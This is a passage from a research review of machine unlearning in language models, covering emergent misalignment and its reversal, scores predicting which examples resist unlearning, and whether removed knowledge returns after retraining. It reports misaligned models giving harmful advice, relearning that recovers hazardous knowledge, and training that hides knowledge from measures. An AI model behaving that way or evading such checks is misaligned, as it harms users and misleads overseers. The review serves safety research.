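RMU reduced abusive advice more than hazardous knowledge in both models, while RepSelect reduced hazardous knowledge more. Sondej and colleagues observe that, on Llama, the older methods matched RepSelect at removing the abusive tendency but not at removing biology knowledge. This may be because RepSelect itself removed much less of the tendency than of the knowledge, as the table shows.

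The researchers chose these settings to make unlearning survive later retraining, so the table may understate how much each method can remove at first. They chose another set to make unlearning withstand prompts containing examples of the unwanted answers. With that set, gradient difference and RMU cut Llama's probability of abusive advice from 0.156 to 0.004 or less, but cut its biology score only from 0.495 to 0.320 and 0.205 respectively. UNDIAL cut the biology score to 0.132 but didn't change the probability of abusive advice. Under both sets of settings, which target looks easier to remove therefore depends on the method.

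Small changes per token can also add up over a long answer. RepSelect's per-token reduction on Llama, from 0.156 to 0.128, makes a particular 50-token passage of abusive advice about 20,000 times less likely. But the model could still give similar advice in other words, so this figure greatly overstates how much less often it would give abusive advice.

Behaviours can be difficult to target because a model may rarely show them. Safety training, for example, can hide a harmful tendency without removing it. Sondej and colleagues therefore taught the model to show the unwanted behaviour before they calculated the unlearning update. Leaving out this step made no difference for hazardous knowledge, but it reduced the improvement on abusive advice, flattery and facts about real people by 14–66%. After this step, ten examples were enough to achieve more than half of the largest reduction in abusive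 advice, and 90 achieved nearly all of it.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. After learning to give wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the resulting misalignment. After 35 updates on secure code, the model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The paper's text gives the number of secure code examples as 120, but 35 batches of four make 140, and a summary table lists 200. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%.

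The narrow habit of writing insecure code was more persistent than the broad one. The model still wrote insecure code more often after training on health advice than after training on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from another subject mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, while examples from the original subject do more to undo the training that caused it.

They also found an internal "toxic persona" feature that helps explain why the broad behaviour is easy to change. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Misconduct on many subjects may therefore depend on a small number of features.

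Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested reversal more systematically. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, to make twelve kinds of training data. Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task. Reversal depended much less on the kind of data, and good examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also mentions several quick ways of realigning a model.

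*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Misalignment in Qwen 2.5 14B dropped sharply after just 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. According to the abstract, the rapid reversal largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. The main text puts more emphasis on the finding that the model could become misaligned again once the lengths were similar.

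Reversal can also be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misalignment almost vanished on standard tests but remained at 0.41% when prompts resembled the original training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of twelve open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research finding that the measured rate can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

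### Does breadth make a behaviour harder to remove?

Emergent misalignment seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that broad tasks are harder to forget. It affects answers about health, money and politics, yet a few good examples can nearly eliminate it while the narrower behaviour of writing insecure code persists.

This may be because a behaviour can appear in many situations but have a simple internal cause. Emergent misalignment would probably count as broad if measured by hidden-state variance, because it affects varied prompts. But if a few features control the behaviour, training may not have to change the model's response to each kind of prompt separately. Toxicity may be harder to remove because its directions differ between layers.

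The broad form of a behaviour may also be easier for a model to learn. Askin and colleagues cite work showing that harmful fine-tuning on one subject more easily produces general misconduct than misconduct confined to that subject. However, a behaviour that is easy to learn may not be easy to remove.

The experiments also differ in more than breadth, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The models had only just acquired the misalignment, and recently learned facts also tend to be easier to remove than those from pre-training. Most of the models had been through safety training before that, so good examples may have just restored their earlier behaviour. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and trying the same reversal on that version would show how much the earlier training matters.

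A smaller comparison in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) fits the original view of breadth. Unlearning a behaviour on a narrower topic was more complete and affected other topics less than unlearning it on a broader one. The comparison covered only two topics, though, so the difference could have causes other than breadth.

No study has tested whether the predictors that Zhang and colleagues examined for tasks also work for behaviours. In the closest experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a small model on artificial data and found that the more accurately it performed a task, the further misalignment in that task spread to other subjects. The experiment covered only six tasks and measured how a behaviour spreads, not how easily unlearning removes it.

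To test this properly, researchers could teach one model a few dozen behaviours and remove each with the same method. Accuracy has no direct equivalent for a behaviour, but they could record how often the model shows it. To measure confidence, they could compare the probabilities of a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. They could also calculate hidden-state variance from the prompts that provoke each behaviour, and count how many internal directions control it. Comparing these last two measures across behaviours would show which kind of breadth, if either, makes a behaviour hard to remove.

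## Can one tell in advance which individual examples will resist?

One can predict only roughly which individual examples will resist unlearning, and no method has passed a demanding test. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their predictors worked for individual questions. Two scores, MRD (Feng and colleagues) and CUD (Cheng and colleagues), have had some success, but they differ slightly in which examples they rate as hard.

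### Why a task-level predictor can fail on single questions

Zhang and colleagues suspect that within a task, other influences, which they did not identify, matter more than the properties they measured.

A measure can predict which tasks a model will forget without predicting which individual questions it will forget. Suppose a model's average confidence is 70% on one task and 90% on another, and it forgets the first more completely because that task's questions resemble one another. Confidence would then predict which task the model forgets more completely, but not which questions it forgets within either task.

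Outcomes for individual questions are also noisier than task averages, because under random labels they depend partly on which labels each question draws. This luck largely cancels out in an average over 1,000 questions. But a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the missing correlation. With 1,000 questions, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level, while with 19 tasks it would have to reach 0.46. Zhang and colleagues give no coefficients, so it is unclear how close to zero the correlations were.

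The result also counts against the simple model of random-label training, in which confident answers take longer to weaken. In a real network, training on other questions may matter more than differences in starting confidence.

### Examples learned first tend to be forgotten last

Zhang and colleagues did find that the questions a model relearned first were typically the ones it had forgotten last. They counted a question as forgotten at the first epoch of random-label training in which the model's confidence in the right answer was 60% or lower. They then trained the same model on the correct answers again and counted a question as relearned when that confidence first reached 60%.

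The link was weak but consistent across tasks, and the exact threshold made little difference in preliminary tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the link is weak because fine-tuning mostly adapts abilities the model already has. The order of learning may then depend more on the model's starting state than on the difficulty of each question.

They measured relearning because a pre-trained model already answers many of the questions correctly and so has no clear moment of first learning them. Measuring relearning could have produced part of the correlation. A question that drops to 60% only near the end of the forgetting run is probably still close to 60% when relearning begins, so the model has less to relearn.

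They also left out every question that the model never forgot or never relearned, and the questions it never forgot resisted most. In any case, a developer could not use this order to predict which questions will resist, because it is known only after a forgetting run.

Research on the forgetting of single examples goes back to image classifiers. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a picture went from correctly to incorrectly classified during ordinary training. In one dataset of handwritten digits, 91.7% were never misclassified in any of the five training runs once the model had learned them. The figure was 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

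The counts were stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs, so some pictures are consistently easier to forget than others. Pictures that the model learned later tended to be forgotten more often, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The pictures forgotten most often had wrong labels or unusual features. The result for language models is in the same direction, but the classifier forgot these pictures by accident while it trained on others, whereas unlearning deliberately makes a model forget chosen examples.

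### Memory Removal Difficulty

Feng and colleagues based MRD on an analogy with the brain, where mild injuries tend to disrupt recent memories more than long-established ones. They reason that if small random changes to a model's weights hardly affect the probability of a text, the model has stored that text firmly and will be slow to unlearn it. The score is

MRD = | average over δ of Σₜ (Pₜ(θ) − Pₜ(θ + δ)) / Pₜ(θ) |

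Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the random noise added to them. Pₜ is the log probability of token t, given the tokens before it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the text through the model and record the log probability of each token.
2. Add a small random number to every weight and record the log probabilities again.
3. Divide each token's change by its original log probability, and add up the results.
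4. Repeat with fresh noise and average.

Suppose an answer has two tokens with log probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0, and noise lowers them to −0.6 and −2.1. The relative changes are −0.20 and −0.05, which add up to −0.25. If this sum also averaged −0.25 across other draws of noise, the MRD would be 0.25.

Nobody can calculate the average over all possible noise exactly, so Feng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over a random sample (the Monte Carlo method). They drew noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 and repeated the calculation 200 times. In a separate test, the estimate stabilised after about 50 repetitions.

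To check the score, they took ten random examples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, unlearned each one separately with several methods, and counted the updates needed. They report that examples with a low MRD needed more updates, and that the order of difficulty was broadly the same across methods. This suggests that difficulty depends partly on the example, not just on the method.

However, ten examples per dataset are very few, and the relation appears only in a plot. Even a correlation of 0.8 across ten examples would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95. The stopping rule may matter too. An example counted as forgotten once the model's ability to reproduce it fell below the pre-unlearning average for all examples, so an example that started far above that average had further to fall.

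### Does unlearning easy examples first help?

Feng and colleagues also used MRD to change how often each example appeared during unlearning, aiming to move from easy examples to hard ones. On TOFU, with the same number of updates, this improved their combined measure of forgetting by an average of 1.12 percentage points and performance on other material by 2.72 points.

Most of the second gain came from gradient ascent, where performance on other material rose by 6.9 points. It rose by 0.6 points with gradient difference, 0.7 with refusal training and 2.8 with NPO. Results on hazardous knowledge were mixed. With NPO, the new sampling lowered accuracy on computer security from 35.0% to 27.7%, but accuracy on biology and chemistry rose slightly.

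It is also unclear which examples the method favoured. The researchers say they intended to favour easy ones, and the step-by-step algorithm does this by making the chance of choosing an example proportional to MRD. In the main text, however, the chance is proportional to 1/MRD, which favours hard examples.

Their theoretical argument for the method uses the version that favours hard examples. It predicts that efficiency will improve by a factor roughly equal to the number of examples, which would be 400 for the TOFU forget set they used. But the calculation assumes that, under random sampling, the model must finish unlearning one example before starting the next, when it actually makes progress on all of them during the same run. Without that assumption, the predicted improvement is only the number of updates the hardest example needs divided by the average number needed per example.

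### Problems with the reasoning behind MRD

Feng and colleagues link MRD to curvature, which describes how quickly the slope of the log probability changes as the weights move. Noise pushes a text's probability up along the slope as often as down, so the effect of the slope cancels out on average. What remains is approximately

MRD ≈ (σ²/2) × Σₜ (total curvature for token t / Pₜ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the sign is ignored. High curvature should therefore mean a high MRD, which marks an easy example. Yet Feng and colleagues also argue that high curvature makes a model less sensitive to changes in its weights, so that unlearning needs larger or more numerous updates. That would make the same example hard. Their later discussion returns to the view that low curvature marks a hard example, which is the only reading that fits the formula.

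A second problem is that the score can make text with a high initial probability look easier to unlearn, although Feng and colleagues argue that such text resists unlearning. They reason that dividing by a larger Pₜ gives a smaller score. But Pₜ is a log probability, which moves closer to zero as the probability rises. It is about −0.105 for a token with a probability of 90% and −2.303 for one with a probability of 10%, so with equal curvature the likely token would add about 22 times as much to the score.

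On this point, the paper's measurements on TOFU agree with the formula rather than with the paper's argument. The table shows the average MRD for groups of examples, where a lower score means the examples are harder to unlearn.

| Property of the example | MRD when the property is low | MRD when it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of meaning and grammar | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Frequency in the training set | 0.64 | 0.25 |
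| Initial probability | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Rare words | 0.39 | 0.72 |

According to these scores, examples that are hard to unlearn are simple and frequent, with few rare words, but they do not have a high initial probability. The frequency finding agrees with the experiments on rare and frequent biographies.

Length may explain some of these differences. Feng and colleagues write that they adjusted MRD for length, but the formula sums the changes over all tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. Their sample complex example has a 46-word answer about an author's contribution to fiction, while the simple one is "Her mother was a nurse." Their samples of infrequent examples and of examples with rare words are also longer than their counterparts. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would show whether complexity still mattered.

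The algorithm used to compute MRD also differs from the definition, which could change what MRD measures. The definition averages over the noise before taking the absolute value, so the effect of the slope cancels out. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each result first and then averages, so the effect of the slope remains. This effect is proportional to the noise scale σ, while the effect of curvature is proportional to σ², so for small enough noise the algorithm mainly measures the slope.

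This could make the score more useful, because gradient ascent follows the slope and random noise almost never does. In a model with seven billion weights, the part of a random change along any particular direction is typically about 1/84,000 of its total size. A text could therefore withstand random noise and still be unlearned quickly by updates that target it.

MRD stayed at around 0.64 when the researchers varied the perturbation setting from 1 to 4, which is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If the setting represents the size of the noise, the formula predicts a 16-fold increase in the score. MRD could still be a practical indicator, but the main reason to trust it is now the small validation experiment.

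### Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty

Cheng and colleagues examine the pathways a model uses to process an example for signs that it will be hard to unlearn. They treat the model as a set of components that pass their output to later ones: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A circuit is the set of connections between components that matter most for a particular answer.

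To find a circuit, a researcher could replace the signal on one connection at a time and see how much the answer changes. This would be slow, since the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model used for TOFU has more than 380,000 connections. Edge attribution estimates all the effects at once:

importance of a connection ≈ change in the sender's output × effect of the receiver's input on the answer

Researchers measure the change in the sender's output by comparing the original text with an altered one, such as a sentence with "are" in place of "is". If no suitable alteration exists, they can set the sender's output to zero instead. For example, if the sender's output changes by 0.2 and each unit of change at the receiver alters the answer's score by 1.5, the estimated importance is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. A more accurate version averages the effect per unit of change over several steps between the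 two texts, because that effect may not be constant.

CUD compares each example's circuit with two reference circuits, one for easy examples and one for hard ones. To find those examples, Cheng and colleagues adapted a search method that *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced for images. The method repeatedly unlearns different selections of examples, searching for those on which the model's loss ends up high (easy) or stays low (hard). The researchers ran the search five times, kept the examples that came up every time, and extracted each group's circuit from the original model.

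With s_E for an example's similarity to the easy circuit and s_H for its similarity to the hard one, the score is

CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

If an example has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one, its CUD is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. Swapping the similarities gives 0.67. Equal similarities always give 0.5, whether the example closely resembles both circuits or neither, so a score near 0.5 can mean that the reference circuits are uninformative about that example.

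### How well CUD separates easy from hard

Cheng and colleagues used CUD to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and compared them with the benchmark's default set. The table shows their removal score, which falls as the model's answers share more words with the correct ones.

| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
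| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

The order was the same under all four methods. Removing the hard set also did slightly more damage, with an average score of 64.3 on retained material, compared with 66.7 for the default set and 68.0 for the easy one. The method still mattered more than the examples. On the default set, the best and worst methods were about 25 points apart, whereas the average gap between the easy and hard sets was about 17 points. (The methods that removed most also tended to damage retained material more.)

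The separation changed little when the researchers used different measures of similarity between circuits, and CUD had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02). The separation also appeared in a different task, where GPT-2 and Llama 3 had to forget which films users liked. Removal scores there were about 20 points lower on the hard set than on the default set, and 6 to 7 points higher on the easy set.

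Cheng and colleagues describe CUD as a score that developers can calculate before unlearning, but its reference circuits come from examples that unlearning runs had already shown to be easy or hard. They do not report excluding these examples from the sets they later tested. If the hard set included them, part of its low score was a known result rather than a prediction. A fairer test would use reference circuits from one set of authors to predict results for other authors.

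The reference circuits do not depend entirely on one unlearning method. When the researchers built them with UNDIAL's loss instead of gradient difference, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the originals. If reference circuits also worked for new material, a developer could build them once and reuse them. Building them took about an hour for a tenth of TOFU, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the forget set's size.

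Difficulty may also depend on the subject of an example. Cheng and colleagues list the most frequent words in each group and see no common topic, but several authors' names recur in the hard group, including Kalkidan Abera (20 times) and Hina Ameen (17 times). Facts about the same person may share pathways, or the model may have learned some authors better than others.

### Shallow and deep pathways

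According to Cheng and colleagues, easy examples rely more on connections between the early and middle layers, while hard examples rely more on later layers and on direct links to the output. In the 16-layer Llama model, with layers numbered from 0, these were some of the clearest differences:

| Connection | Share of easy circuits | Share of hard circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 to layer 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
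| Input to layer 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| Layer 6 to layer 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Layer 9 to output | 20.0% | 36.0% |

Easy circuits also used a few connections repeatedly, whereas hard circuits spread their activity more widely. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can remove an easy example by disrupting a few important connections, but must make coordinated changes in many places to remove a hard one.

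Every connection in the table appears in both kinds of circuit, so the difference is one of degree. The percentages are consistent with about 75 circuits in each group. With groups of that size, the difference between two percentages would typically have a sampling error of six to eight points. The largest difference, 24 points, is about three times that error. The smallest of the ten that the researchers list for hard circuits, 6.6 points, is no larger than expected by chance.

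They also picked these connections from a very large number, so some would differ noticeably by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single connection, because nearly all the connections typical of easy circuits start in the first few layers. This is still only a correlation, but researchers could test whether deep pathways cause resistance by restricting unlearning updates to the later layers and seeing whether the hard examples become easier to remove.

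### The two scores slightly disagree

Cheng and colleagues calculated both scores for the examples in TOFU, converting MRD to 1 − MRD/2 so that high values meant hard on both scales. The correlation was −0.27, so examples that are hard by one score tend to be slightly easier by the other.

If MRD and CUD scores both followed a normal distribution, only about 41% of the examples in the harder half by one score would also be in the harder half by the other. A developer who used MRD to find the examples that score as hard on CUD would therefore do worse than by picking at random, which would give 50%.

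Cheng and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different kinds of difficulty, with MRD reflecting sensitivity to small disturbances and CUD reflecting the structure of the computation. Length could also make the scores differ, since MRD adds up changes over all tokens and CUD is unrelated to length. The validation experiments also differed. Feng and colleagues counted the updates needed to forget one example at a time, while Cheng and colleagues measured how much of a whole set a model had forgotten. Each score may predict the outcome it was tested against, or one of them may not predict much.

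Researchers could test this by calculating both scores for a few hundred examples, unlearning each example separately, and comparing the predictions with the number of updates needed and with how much of each example the model retained. The test should also include simpler predictors, such as the length of the text and its initial probability. Cheng and colleagues compared the two scores only with each other.

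They also argue that MRD is meaningful only if researchers recalculate it as unlearning proceeds, and present CUD as the metric that predicts difficulty in advance. But MRD is closer to a real forecast in this respect, because it needs only the original model and the example, whereas CUD depends on earlier unlearning runs.

### What makes a picture hard to unlearn

Image classifiers take little enough compute to retrain that researchers can compare an unlearned model with one trained without the pictures to be forgotten. These comparisons show that the same picture can be hard to unlearn by one standard and easy by another.

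Fan and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 for the worst-case forget set, the pictures that a classifier would still recognise best after unlearning. A model retrained without a random tenth of the pictures misclassified 5.28% of that tenth, while one retrained without the worst-case tenth misclassified none of it. The worst-case pictures were mostly typical ones, which the model could recognise from similar pictures still in the training set. In a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, many of the worst-case pictures showed blonde women, whom the model classified easily.

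Such pictures are hard to unlearn if the goal is to make the model fail on them, but matching the retrained model requires almost no change. Continuing to train only the last layers on the retained pictures brought the model within 0.08 percentage points of the retrained one, averaged over four measures. Training on random labels left a gap of 24.88 points on the worst-case set, compared with 4.38 on random sets, because it made the model treat these pictures differently from ordinary pictures it had never seen.

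*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) predicts the opposite, that unlearning will take longer for unusual examples, which models often learn late. It measures memorisation as the chance that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the chance that it would get it right without having seen it. A typical picture might score 0.99 − 0.98, or 0.01, and an odd one 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75. If the goal is to match a model retrained without the example, only the odd picture requires much change.

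This may also help explain why researchers disagree about language models. Zhang and colleagues found that the examples learned first were forgotten last, but they measured the loss of confidence in the right answer, not the distance from a retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) likewise concludes that how hard unlearning is depends on both what is being deleted and how strictly the result is compared with retraining.

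Four properties that seem to indicate how hard an example is to unlearn can be measured only by carrying out the unlearning. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, removed pictures one at a time with four methods, tested six possible signs of difficulty, and found these four useful: how much general performance fell, how far the weights moved, how many steps unlearning took, and whether an attacker could still tell that the picture had been in the training set.

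The first of these is also partly a result of how the researchers measured success, because their score includes performance on test pictures. Under three of the methods, the score's rank correlation with test accuracy was between 0.91 and almost 1.

Rizwan and colleagues found no clear relation between difficulty and the other two signs, although both were available beforehand. These were similarity to the rest of the training data and distance from the decision boundary, which is the image classifier's counterpart to the margin between a right and a wrong answer. The result for distance matches what Zhang and colleagues found for confidence in individual questions. Cheng and colleagues, however, cite both similarity and distance as factors that explain difficulty.

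A more successful forecast uses records from the original training. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, 2025) calculated a "privacy loss" for each picture from the size of its gradients at 35 points during training. The privacy loss limits how much the picture could have changed the trained model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an upper limit on the number of unlearning steps grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so doubling a large loss adds a roughly fixed number of steps to this limit.

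In one set of experiments, researchers sorted pictures into five forget sets of 1,000 and unlearned each set by training the model further on the rest of the data. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to come within 5% of a model retrained without them. The pictures ranked hardest by privacy loss also took longer to unlearn than those ranked hardest by three other scores.

Even here the prediction was for groups of pictures, although the proof covers single pictures. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did not test language models. Applying their method to one would require saved versions from throughout its training, which developers rarely release. For pictures, though, a gradient measured at a single point halfway through training gave a reasonable approximation, so a few saved versions might be enough.

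## Does a task that is easily forgotten stay forgotten?

A task that is easily forgotten does not necessarily stay forgotten. A model's accuracy on a task can fall to chance while its hidden states still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a little more training often restores the ability. No published study appears to have tested whether the properties that predict easy forgetting also predict lasting removal.

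### Linear probes

Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether random labels had erased a skill or only changed the model's output. They gave the model a question and one of its answer options, then took the hidden state from the fifth-to-last layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and uses the sum to classify the option as right or wrong.

The researchers fitted the probe's weights on a task's training questions and tested the probe on new ones. A hidden state often contains more numbers than there were training examples, so a probe could memorise the examples. To prevent this, they penalised large weights and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. Results were similar across layers, except in the very early and very late ones.

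The researchers probed the original model, the fine-tuned model and the model trained on random labels. Training the model on random labels hardly affected the probes' accuracy, even on tasks where its own answers had become random. The researchers therefore call even successful forgetting "shallow".

A probe that succeeds on new questions shows that the hidden states still contain useful information, but not that the model could use it. The probe learns from correct labels, so it may acquire part of the skill itself. For example, it could learn to judge entailment partly from features that track how many words two sentences share. The best control would be a probe on a model that never had the skill, but no such model exists for tasks like entailment. Even the original Llama 2 had some ability on many of the tasks.

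A failed probe does not show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although specially written prompts can still extract the hazardous knowledge. A probe detects only what is active in the hidden states for a given prompt, and the weights may hold knowledge that a different prompt would activate.

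### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test whether another model can still use what remains in the hidden states. Activation patching means replacing hidden states in one model with those from another and observing how the output changes. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) needs three models: a full model that learned all the TOFU authors, a retain model that never saw the authors to be forgotten, and the unlearned model. The calculation has four steps:

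1. Give the full model a question and its correct answer, and record the log probability of the answer's key words.
2. In one layer, replace the full model's hidden states with the retain model's at the positions where it predicts those words. Record how far the log probability falls, and call this R. Repeat for every layer.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, and call the fall U.
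4. Keep the layers where R is above 0.05 and combine them:

UDS = Σ (R × U/R, with U/R limited to between 0 and 1) / Σ R

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model's hidden states are no more useful to the full model than those of a model never trained on the facts.

In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearning method had trained the model to prefer a refusal. In layer 13, R was 1.299 and U was 0.299, so U/R was 0.23. The score across all layers was 0.21, so most of the knowledge remained. For the same example, the score was 0.80 with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to translate a hidden state into words. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can distort hidden states so that the final step alone cannot decode them, though the model's later layers still can.

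The score worked as intended on models with known training data. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. The researchers also compared 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 trained without it. A randomly chosen model from the second group scored higher than one from the first about 97% of the time, and a cutoff of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

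They then tested the score on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods. It was more stable overall than 19 other measures when they compressed the models or briefly retrained them on the forgotten material. When they chose each method's best settings without using UDS, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77. A form of refusal training scored lowest, at 0.25.

Depth also varied with the kind of answer. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the average score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.03 to 0.05 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes", which changes deeper layers, but has no such connection with a person's name. The result comes from one model and 21 yes-or-no questions, and it does not show that random labels remove yes-or-no tasks more deeply.

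UDS would be hard to apply to the tasks in the 2024 study because it needs a retain model to set its scale. Without one, developers can still use the third step alone to rank unlearned models in almost the same order as the full UDS, but they can't tell how close any model is to complete removal. The published tests also cover only short answers about invented authors, and the models had learned those answers in fine-tuning.

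### Recovering what a model seemed to have lost

In 2024, Deeb and Roger introduced a test of whether unlearning removes facts or hides them. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from these, such as the years of unrelated events. An improvement on the untrained facts suggests that the model still held them. Retraining recovered most of the original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training, for all three unlearning methods they tried. It recovered much less on invented birthdays that models had learned in fine-tuning, except when the unlearning method was RMU.

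Later research found that retraining can bring back removed facts without including any of them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Questions asking for the full names of other authors brought back the forgotten names. Questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations were much less effective, so the form of the question mattered more than its subject.

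An unlearned model can recover forgotten material when it is fine-tuned on harmless text. An earlier benchmark paper attributed this to the text sharing a topic with the forgotten material, but its tests gave the most relevant texts more updates. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* equalised the number of updates, most of the difference between texts disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much forgotten material as text about the character. A developer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

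*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered unlearned facts without adding any knowledge to the models. Questions that require several steps of reasoning usually recovered facts more often than direct questions did.

Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned the material does not guarantee that the material is removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean, and a comparison model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the comparison model's output probabilities in both languages until the two were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

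A new, randomly initialised network that copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. The hidden ability therefore seems to survive in the old weights, and copying only the outputs into new weights leaves it behind. To save computing power, Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

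Here α sets how much of the old network to overwrite and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged network was then trained to copy the unlearned model's outputs. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much compute as that retraining. That would still be a lot of compute for a large model.

### Does depth predict recovery?

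*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that internal measurements can forecast recovery. It examined 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU authors. Its measure, J-Access, translates hidden states from the middle and later layers into words and checks whether part of a forgotten author's name is among the ten strongest candidates, using only questions where the model does not give the name. A score of 1 matches the original model, and 0 matches a model that never saw the authors. The median was 0.69, so most models still had much of their internal access to the names.

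The researchers retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered more facts (0.35). But among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, where a developer would most need a forecast, the correlation between J-Access and how much they recovered was only 0.18.

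Depth, as measured by UDS, separated the extreme cases well:

| Method | UDS | Share of tested facts that returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.34 | 80% |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 70% |

Scores between these extremes predicted less reliably how many facts would return. A model trained to prefer refusals had a UDS of 0.81, and only 2% of the facts returned. Other models scored 0.75 to 0.78, and 28–39% of the facts returned.

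Those other models were trained to lower J-Access. Stronger training lowered it from 0.67 to 0.55 but increased the share of returning facts from 28% to 39%. UDS hardly changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the training hid the knowledge from the measure, so developers should keep such measures for testing.

### What relearning costs compared with learning

Fast recovery does not prove that an ability survived, because a capable model may also learn a new skill quickly. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their models on correct answers, they had to reduce the learning rate a hundredfold to keep the models from learning every example in one epoch. Without a model that never had the skill for comparison, it is unclear how much of this speed came from earlier knowledge.

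Marosi and Antal (2026) made this comparison in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using small models trained on chess games. The skill was responding legally to check. For the never-taught models, they left the games intact but excluded moves made while in check from the training loss. These models still received those moves as input but were not trained to predict them.

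Other models learned the skill and then lost it in one of three ways. Some continued training for a short or long period without the signal for moves in check. Others underwent gradient ascent or a version of RMU. The researchers then restored the signal and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave legal replies a total probability of 0.6.

In models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters, those never taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach the target level than those that had lost it, depending on how it was lost. Both groups started with the same probability of legal replies, so a higher initial score does not explain the difference. The comparison covers 26 of the 52 models that had lost the skill. It leaves out the fastest recoveries, because the other 26 had already returned to the target level during preparatory training that contained no signal for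 moves in check.

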